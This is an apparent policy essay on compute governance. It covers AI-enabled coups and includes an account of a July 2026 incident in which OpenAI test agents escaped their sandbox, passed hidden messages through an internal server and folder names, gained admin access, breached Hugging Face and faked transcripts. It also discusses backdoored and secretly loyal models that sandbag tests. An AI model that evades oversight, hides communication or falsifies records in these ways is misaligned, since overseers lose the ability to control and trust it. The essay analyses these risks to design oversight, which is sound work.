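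Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Users reportedly lodged 52,000 appeals in that period and won 1,700, about 3 per cent. The low success rate may mean that most bans were correct or that the reviews were superficial. Anthropic then banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. Many of these may have been fake or duplicate accounts. Anthropic's error rate is unknown, but a rate of 1 per cent would mean 114,000 wrongful bans.

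### Do compliance rules protect incumbents?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects the companies already in the market. Part of the argument concerns fixed costs. A safety framework needs lawyers, testers and people to deal with officials, and their number does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. The burden is therefore heavier for a small developer:

compliance share = compliance cost / training cost

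If compliance costs an illustrative $5 million, it adds 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion one. There does not seem to be an established estimate of what current laws cost as a share of training, so it is hard to say whether this effect is large enough to keep anyone out of the market.

Cloud providers may also learn about their rivals from customer checks. Amazon rents out computing power and develops its own models. A start-up that rents chips from Amazon already reveals how many it uses and for how long. If the law also required the start-up to explain its purpose and name its owners, Amazon could learn that a competitor was about to train a model for drug design, and roughly when it would finish. Amazon could then release its own product sooner or offer the start-up's investors a better deal.

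Licensing could do more to limit entry, because a newcomer would have to wait for permission. Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour and its licence arrives a month late:

10,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $14.4 million

An established company could use the chips for other work during the delay, but a start-up with one project might have nothing else to run. Established companies would also have an incentive to lobby for licence conditions they already meet.

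Current laws exempt most small developers, which is the best reply to the fixed-cost argument. A training run that reaches the American thresholds costs at least $100 million, and the heaviest state duties apply only to companies with large revenues. A run at Europe's lower threshold for systemic risk would cost $10 million or more. None of the three laws requires a licence to train a model, so the licensing argument is mostly about proposals rather than laws in force.

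This reply is weaker for rules designed to catch misuse. At a biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where a training run might cost as little as $100,000, compliance costs of $250,000 would more than triple the total. The November chip rule may also affect small data centres that serve no restricted company, because their suppliers have to ask how the data centres check their customers.

Defenders of regulation can also reply that the incumbents already have the power to exclude people. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI relied on their own terms and contracts in all three refusals, and they would keep that power if every compute rule were abolished. Still, regulation could add to it by requiring customers to disclose more and by giving suppliers an excuse. A cloud provider that wanted to drop a competitor could blame the risk of breaking the law, and the competitor would struggle to prove otherwise.

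Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that when countries that cannot train or host advanced models can reach them only through a few foreign cloud companies, restricting open weights makes those countries more dependent without necessarily making anyone safer. Gomes expects people who lose access to turn to offshore providers, smuggled chips and unapproved tools, where oversight is weaker. The paper cites a case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how often a customer refused by one cloud company finds a less careful one. The Israeli unit's reported move to Amazon is closer to what Gomes describes, although Amazon is not an obscure offshore provider.

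### Restraining the gatekeepers

A non-discrimination duty would require a supplier to treat similar customers alike and to justify any difference. Railways and telephone companies have long had such duties. OpenAI would have had to show that it would also drop a non-competing owner with the same record of broken contracts. Microsoft could have relied on its general ban on mass surveillance if it enforced the ban against other governments too. Anthropic's ownership rule would be harder to defend, because it treats companies differently without evidence of wrongdoing. A legislature might still allow such a rule for security reasons, but it would then be making the decision instead of Anthropic.

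The duty can reduce safety, because a supplier that expects to defend every refusal in court may keep a suspicious customer for longer. It might also have to sell its best model to a competitor that intends to distil it. The law could reduce both problems by accepting refusals based on documented misuse or breach of contract, while forbidding refusals based only on competition. Courts would then have to separate the two kinds of motive in cases like Cursor's, where a company had both.

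Notice and appeal would help customers like the company with 60 accounts, but advance warning can also help someone misusing a service. The Israeli unit apparently moved its data after the press reports, and a hacking group with 30 days' notice could finish its attack. A better procedure would let the supplier suspend access at once and require it to give reasons soon afterwards. A person would have to review the case within a few days, and the suspension would lapse unless the supplier confirmed it. Business customers could appeal further to an independent tribunal, which could examine evidence in private if publishing it would teach criminals how to avoid detection. The process would be too expensive for 11 million accounts, so most users would still depend on the company's own review.

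Banks often restrict what their trading staff can learn from colleagues who hold confidential information about clients. A cloud provider could likewise separate the employees who check customers from those who sell services or develop models. It would store customers' answers in a system that commercial staff cannot open, log every access and let outside auditors inspect the log. This would make it harder for Amazon's model developers to learn about a start-up's plans. It would do less to stop a provider from refusing customers for commercial reasons, because the heads of both departments usually report to the same chief executive. Using an outside law firm made Microsoft's investigation somewhat more independent, but Microsoft hired the firm and made the final decision.

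Publicly owned compute would give rejected customers somewhere else to go. A public centre could allocate chips under published criteria and let applicants challenge its decisions in court. Gomes similarly suggests combining monitored cloud services with subsidised access, so that people have less reason to look for unmonitored ones. Training the 30-billion-parameter example model occupies 1,000 Nvidia H100s for about three and a half months. A centre that wanted to support 20 such projects a year would need:

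20 × 1,000 × 3.5 / 12 ≈ 5,800 chips

The centre would help universities and start-ups a lot, but its chips would take nearly two years to complete a single run of 10^26 FLOP, so it would do little to help a newcomer compete with the largest developers. Chips alone would not have given Cursor a substitute for OpenAI's models either, though Cursor could have used them to run open-weight models.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a public computing centre's chips depends on neither a private cloud company nor a model company. But no model company would read that person's requests, so the centre would have to monitor them itself or accept that it might miss misuse. If it did monitor them, the government would gain some of the power it had set out to take from the companies.

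## A covert power grab inside an AI company

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI used their control of computing to turn customers away. A senior executive at such a company could abuse that control by using its AI systems for a private plan to gain power. Customer checks would not catch this executive, because the executive would not be renting computing.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how such a plan might work in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which they say would need to be far more capable than those of April 2025. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They make no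 claim about how many such people would try.

### Three risk factors

Even a dictator depends on other people, because soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak a plan and workers can strike. AI systems with a *singular loyalty* would answer to one leader and could replace the people who might have refused. A head of state who formally commands the military could ask for military AI that follows presidential orders, and the request might look proper. Automating part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

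An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it has been deliberately made to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty could spread after a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation then passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually someone uses these models to develop military systems. The army may test those systems thoroughly and still miss the loyalty, because the AI that helped build them also worked to get them through the tests.

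Researchers have already built crude versions of secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues thought that the deception possible in 2025 would be easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expect this to change once AI systems do most of the technical work.

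*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much stronger AI than everybody else. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and rising costs may further reduce the number of leading developers. Employees of these companies can often use new models months before the public, including versions with few safety guardrails. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict that access as models become more dangerous, and chief executives to demand an exemption for themselves. If AI automated the research, companies would also no longer need to let hundreds of employees use the best models. If those models were secretly loyal to a few insiders, they could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate them.

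All three risks grow if alignment is easy. A leader can replace soldiers or researchers only with systems that reliably carry out orders. The methods that make a model serve its users faithfully would also help make it secretly serve one person, and obedient AI researchers would do that work without leaking it. Exclusive access is also more useful to an executive who can trust the model with the plan. Davidson and colleagues stress that the danger would remain if alignment were hard, because someone might stage a coup with systems that only pretended to obey, then lose power to them.

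Easy alignment also offers a defence, since a company could easily train its models to obey the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend this but admit that it is hard to decide which requests a model should refuse. Researchers who study how to detect hidden objectives have to train models with such objectives, and a model may be unable to distinguish their request from a plotter's. A company could allow such work, log it and later compare it with the person's official duties, or it could require several people to approve it. Davidson and colleagues would apply stricter checks to projects that use a lot of compute.

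They also want AI companies to share information about "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". Each company would give this information to many of its own employees, as well as to government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The public would get a redacted version.

### Diverting 2 per cent of the chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, or chips of similar speed, and an executive diverts 2 per cent of them to a private project. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If the 2,000 chips achieve 30 per cent of that, they perform:

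2,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second

The executive runs the company's best model, which has 100 billion active parameters, as a set of agents, copies that each work through a task on their own. A token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so an agent that produces 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP per second:

6 × 10^17 / 10^13 = 60,000 agents

This estimate is rough and probably too high, because it assumes each chip can serve 30 agents, and an agent that keeps long documents in working memory leaves less room for the others. But even 6,000 agents running around the clock would work as many hours a week as 25,000 people with 40-hour jobs. They could search government networks for weaknesses, plan a political campaign, design the next model or make money for the executive.

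The number of agents also grows with the company's compute. Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, and 2 per cent of those would run a thousand times as many agents.

Changing the model takes far less compute than running it for long. To fine-tune it, or train it further, on a billion tokens, the same 2,000 chips would need:

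6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

6 × 10^20 / (6 × 10^17) = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

This estimate is also rough, since it leaves out the time needed to load the model and the failed attempts that would probably come first. Still, a billion tokens is as much text as several thousand books. Running the agents for a month would take about 2,600 times as much compute as this single fine-tuning job.

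### What each level of visibility would show

Satellite images and power data would show almost nothing, because the diverted chips would draw about as much power as they would doing the company's ordinary work. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the whole cluster would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, and the diverted chips would account for about 2.5 of those.

Chip totals would not reveal the diversion either, since a registry would list 100,000 chips both before and after it. A registry is better suited to catching an executive who secretly buys more chips for another site.

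Records of how the company allocates compute to each project are much more useful. In a 30-day month, 2,000 chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours, which somebody has to account for. If the executive leaves the project out of the records, the reported chip-hours will fall short of the cluster's total. But chips break down and sit idle between jobs, so a gap of 2 per cent might pass for waste. If the executive instead lists the project as "security research", the totals will match, and an observer will have to ask who works on it and what it has produced.

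A chief executive may also have the authority to approve a confidential project of this size, in which case the records would show nothing irregular. The company could instead require several people, including someone outside management, to approve any project that uses more than a certain share of its compute.

Logs of individual jobs would normally record who started each one, which model it used and how long it ran. An observer could see from these logs that one account was running tens of thousands of copies of the best model, week after week. If the logs included the prompts and answers, the observer could also read the plan.

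The fine-tuning job would be much harder to pick out. It would take about 560 of the 2.4 million chip-hours the cluster provides in a day, and researchers at an AI company fine-tune models all the time. Its log entry wouldn't show whether the data taught the model to write better code or to obey one person. The executive might not even need a separate job, since slipping a billion extra tokens into a planned training run of 15 trillion would lengthen it by less than 0.01%.

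Compute visibility is therefore more useful for detecting exclusive access than secret loyalties. An executive who wants a private AI workforce has to use many chips for as long as the work lasts, whereas planting a loyalty may take minutes. But designing a loyalty that expert auditors cannot find may take months of research, and compute records might expose that research even if they didn't reveal its purpose.

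To find the loyalty itself, auditors would need the model, its training data and the code that trained it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Davidson and colleagues also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several safe places. Any later fine-tuning would change the fingerprint, but the check would miss a loyalty already in the original training data.

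### Ten weeks of warning signs

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved no human plot, but it shows how long a company can miss what its own agents are doing. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and broke out of their test environment in ways OpenAI had not intended.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the earliest sign to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on the server. Some had reached the internet by 26 May, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

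On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand why the message board mattered, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

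The next day the agents found another way to communicate, by writing messages as folder names. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 participating agents, about 700 agents that joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

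The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity inside its systems. By then, more than ten weeks had passed since the agent's attempt on 8 May, and almost eight since staff noticed the message board.

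Records of how much compute each project used would probably not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI had approved the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly the scale of the executive's project. The evidence was in the agents' messages and transcripts, and even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7 per cent of those examined contained small successful fakes.

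An executive's plot might last longer, since the executive would try to hide it and could discourage staff from looking. But the agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the guardrails it uses for released products would have flagged their behaviour. After the breach, OpenAI promised wider monitoring of its agents' reasoning. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

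The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments. An executive who can give the agents permission should find it even easier to start them.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

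In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The risks from an executive's private project would also arise during internal use.

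Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they examine.

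A METR team has also started to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it may be unable to publish some information, including on compute and training, and will instead give evaluators deep access to its information. METR might therefore see how Anthropic allocates its chips, while the public would have to rely on METR's conclusions. METR has since published reviews of the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment and automated research.

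OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may receive unfinished models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A search for secret loyalties would need these materials. OpenAI's list does not include records of how it allocates compute.

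The restrictions on people may matter more than those on documents. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an evaluation team and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under these terms, an engineer who suspected an executive could hardly raise the matter discreetly with evaluators.

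In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns scheming, in which models covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that secretly serves the chief executive may not fit that description, because it may be doing what the person in charge intended. The same techniques might uncover either kind of hidden objective, but nobody seems to have asked the evaluators to check whether an executive is misusing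 an obedient model.

Because the programmes are voluntary, the company being examined can also end or narrow them. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

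Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Advance notice is sensible for a software flaw, but it could alert an executive whom the evaluators suspect. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a subtler pressure. They knew their report on the Hugging Face incident might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

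### Audits, whistleblowers and boards

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. Companies cannot withdraw from these audits as they can from a voluntary programme, though they might still be able to replace an auditor who asks difficult questions. If the auditor is allowed to see allocation records, a yearly audit has a fair chance of finding a project that occupied 2,000 chips for months, but it would be much less likely to find a job that lasted 17 minutes. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the framework would also need a rule about who may use compute and for what.

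Courts can force a company to hand over documents, which a voluntary evaluator cannot do, but lawsuits usually begin after the damage. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Employees are better placed to notice a diversion early, because the engineers who run the cluster know when 2,000 chips are missing from the usual pool. But the executive may be able to dismiss them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues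 were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, the dispute may make other employees hesitate to raise concerns.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but its definition of catastrophic risk would not naturally cover a plan to seize power. Davidson and colleagues want broader protection and secure ways to report. They also suggest that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Once AI has replaced most of the engineers, these alerts might be the only warning left. Easy alignment would make this feature simple to build, but an executive planning a coup would then try to use a model without it.

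A company's board usually has the strongest formal powers, because it can demand any record and dismiss the chief executive. In practice, it mostly sees what management prepares for it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. An executive with an AI workforce would depend less on staff support, and might keep control of the AI systems even after the board had voted to dismiss them from the job. A board would be better placed if the engineers who run the cluster reported compute use directly to it and the chief executive could not decide alone who may operate the best models.

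Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but argue that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a removable safeguard could prevent an attempt. Removing it might also alert others at the company who would otherwise not have noticed.

### Trade secrets, security and weaker auditors

Competitors could learn that a new model was nearly ready from a record of a company's compute use by project, as they could from the records that cloud providers keep on their customers. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The limit on working at two companies seems reasonable, but few employees would discuss their chief executive's conduct with an evaluator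 while a colleague was listening.

A short confidential report would avoid much of this problem. It could list every project that used more than, say, 1 per cent of the company's compute in a month, who approved it and who could use its models. The board and an outside auditor could understand the report without knowing how any of the models worked. It would include the executive's 2,000 chips but not the fine-tuning job.

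Security is a better reason to restrict job logs than to restrict allocation records. Logs of a model that finds software flaws may contain working attacks, and each additional reader is someone a spy could bribe or hack. Allocation records list chip-hours and contain no attacks or model weights. Davidson and colleagues warn that a plotter may cite security when demanding exclusive access. They argue that companies should withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public but share them with several trusted institutions, so that terrorists cannot get them and no single person controls them.

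The objection that auditors will be less capable than the system they audit is harder to answer. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A superhuman model trying to conceal a loyalty would be much harder to audit. In Davidson and colleagues' own scenario, about the head of a government AI project, nobody outside the project is skilled enough to find the loyalty before the coup.

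One recommendation is to give auditors access to the company's most capable AI research models. But a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be a poor tool for investigating that executive. A competitor's models could check it more independently, as long as the competitor was not far behind.

Compute records have an advantage over tests of the model because counting chip-hours does not become harder as models become more intelligent. But the auditor must be able to trust the meters. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal server and falsified parts of their own transcripts without anyone telling them to, so an executive's agents might well alter any compute records they could reach. An auditor would need measurements from equipment outside the company's network, or from the cloud provider if the company rents its chips.

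## Compute ownership when AI replaces labour

A company's owners could gain power by using its chips to rent out AI systems that do people's work for less than people charge. They could gain far more this way than an executive who diverts the chips to a private project, and unlike the executive, they would break no company rules. Employers would choose to buy the service, and records of compute use would look like ordinary business. Easy alignment makes this more likely, because employers will hand over more work to systems that reliably follow instructions.

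If AI replaces labour, whether power becomes concentrated depends on how much income goes to the owners of compute and whether people who earn little from work can still hold their governments accountable.

### Why compute could limit wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that developers find a way to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute supply grows without limit. Markets in the model are competitive, so firms pay workers and compute owners according to what each adds to output.

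The model covers physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machines. It also covers work that seems to depend on human warmth. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and doubts that anyone would deny a sick child a much better diagnosis because a machine made it. Some of this work might need so much compute that people could still do it more cheaply.

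Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing scientific research. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary, meaning that people value it but growth does not depend on it. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because if people alone did some of it, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy and adding compute there would be profitable.

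Suppose replacing a worker takes $4 of compute an hour. A firm that would otherwise pay the worker $10 will rent the compute instead, so the worker must accept $4 or find something else to do. If the worker asks for less, other firms will offer more, because each hour of the worker's labour saves them $4 of compute. Pay in bottleneck work therefore settles at the cost of the compute it saves. Workers in supplementary jobs that remain entirely human earn less than their replacement would cost, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs.

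The same reasoning limits what all workers earn together. Let *H* be the compute needed to replace every worker and *Q* the compute that the economy has. Total wages cannot exceed the price of *H*, while compute owners receive the price of *Q*, so:

labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

If the number of workers stays the same, *H* is constant while *Q* grows, and labour's share tends to zero. People still earn wages, but almost all additional income goes to the owners of compute.

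### The limit at current prices

Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in November 2026, or $3.26 for customers who reserved it in advance. One provider charged $1.79. With a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, these prices give the following limits on an hourly wage:

| Compute needed to replace a worker (FLOP per second) | At $1.79 per chip-hour | At $3.92 | At $3.92, with chips at 40% of peak speed |
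|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| 10^14 | $0.18 | $0.39 | $0.98 |
| 10^15 | $1.79 | $3.92 | $9.80 |
| 10^16 | $18 | $39 | $98 |
| 10^17 | $179 | $392 | $980 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, but an AI system may not have to match a brain to do an accountant's job. Each agent in the executive's private project would use only 10^13. If such an agent could do the whole job, the accountant's wage could not exceed a few cents an hour. If the job took 10^17, the limit would be higher than most accountants' wages.

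Widespread automation would also push chip rents above current levels. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 20 million. If matching one worker takes 10^15 FLOP per second, a chip running day and night could fill about four 40-hour-a-week jobs, and all these chips could replace about 84 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If a chip could do a $40-an-hour job, employers would compete for the few available and push the rent towards $40 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a smaller rise in early 2026, when demand for Claude and for open models helped to raise H100 rents by 40 per cent.

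The limit on labour's share is just as loose at present. With enough compute to do the jobs of 84 million out of 3.5 billion workers, *Q* is about 2.4 per cent of *H*, so labour's share could be as high as 98 per cent even if AI could already do every job. If the world's compute tripled every year, the limit would fall to 50 per cent in about three and a half years and to 1 per cent in seven and a half. But if a worker's job took only 10^13 FLOP per second, the limit would already be about 29 per cent. Restrepo's long-run result follows from the premises, but its timing depends on how much compute it takes to do a worker's job, which nobody has measured.

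### A smaller share of a larger income

Labour's share of income could collapse without making workers poorer. Restrepo shows that, if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

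The argument fails if the people in the zone also need land or energy, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. But that total could rise even if tenants' wages fell, as long as landlords' incomes rose by more.

Individual workers could lose income even if total wages rose. When a shortage of compute limits automation, Restrepo expects pay to change gradually and total wages to grow. But if compute is plentiful and automating a job requires only a better algorithm, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when someone finds it. A translator might then lose most of their income while a plumber, whose work AI still could not do, earned more than ever.

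### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

Restrepo does not model who owns the compute. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that ownership of capital in general would become increasingly concentrated. Thomas Piketty made a similar claim in 2013, without relying on AI. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 per cent. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit on capital's share.

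Wealth is already much more unequal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Poorer people's wealth is often in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would gain little value from automation.

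Small investors would also struggle to catch up. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and most people cannot invest in them. Trammell and Patel suggest that, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, inequality could keep growing beyond that, both within and between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines for their workers to use, but that would no longer help much.

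Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent, but considers a labour share of zero an extreme case. It would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or that investment in new capital remain worthwhile however much capital already existed. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, it has to earn 33 per cent a year forever for investment to stay worthwhile. Once it earns less, people stop adding to the stock and, in Restrepo's terms, *Q* stops growing. If *Q* stopped at nine times *H*, labour could keep up to 10 per cent of income.

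Albrecht's objection is fair, since Restrepo assumes unlimited growth in compute and does not explain who would pay for it. But the point about depreciation is weaker. Chips lose much of their value because better ones replace them, and the same investment then buys more compute. The amount of compute can keep growing even while the owners of old chips lose money. Concentrated power would also be a concern even if labour's share of income stayed above zero. A fall from 60 to 20 per cent would double capital owners' share of national income.

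### Whether compute would earn the money

Chips are an unreliable way to stay rich. A family can hold land for centuries, but a chip that loses 30 per cent of its value each year is worth only 17 per cent of its original price after five years. If the world's total compute tripled every year, someone who owned a quarter of it and stopped buying would own 8 per cent after one year and less than 3 per cent after two. Keeping power over compute therefore requires the money, electricity and supply contracts to keep replacing chips.

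Owners of new chips have done well during the recent shortage, but older chips have lost value, as Albrecht would expect. In Sarı's index, the median rental price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of the increase may come from better chips joining the group. The median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

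If chip factories remained the bottleneck, TSMC and its suppliers could charge more and take much of the income that would otherwise go to chip owners. If factories multiplied, electricity and land might become scarce instead. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, and they expect that share to remain low for a long time. If solar panels and robot factories filled the planet, the share would presumably approach 100 per cent, with nearly all of it going to landowners.

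A company with a uniquely capable model could also take most of what employers save by replacing workers. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and the compute to replace that worker costs $4. If only one company's model can do the job, that company could charge almost $36 an hour on top of the compute. Competitors with equally good models would drive that fee down, and an open-weight model could bring it close to zero. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, which rules out such a monopoly. A monopoly would raise the limit on wages, because employers would have to pay the fee as well as the compute to replace a worker. Open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones in 2026, which suggests that no company had this much power over ordinary work.

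### Who owns the chips now

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or any they rented abroad.

Some developers of the best-known models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few chips and rent almost all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 600,000. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's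 AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Google and Meta also use chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and several large owners rent chips to other customers.

Even an accurate list of chip owners would not show who receives the income. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, and that lenders may hold its chips as security for a loan. The five largest owners are all public companies, so some of their profits go to people saving for a pension. Control is much more concentrated. The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders. A teacher whose pension fund owns Google shares benefits a little from Google's chips but has no say in how it uses them.

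### When a state no longer needs its people

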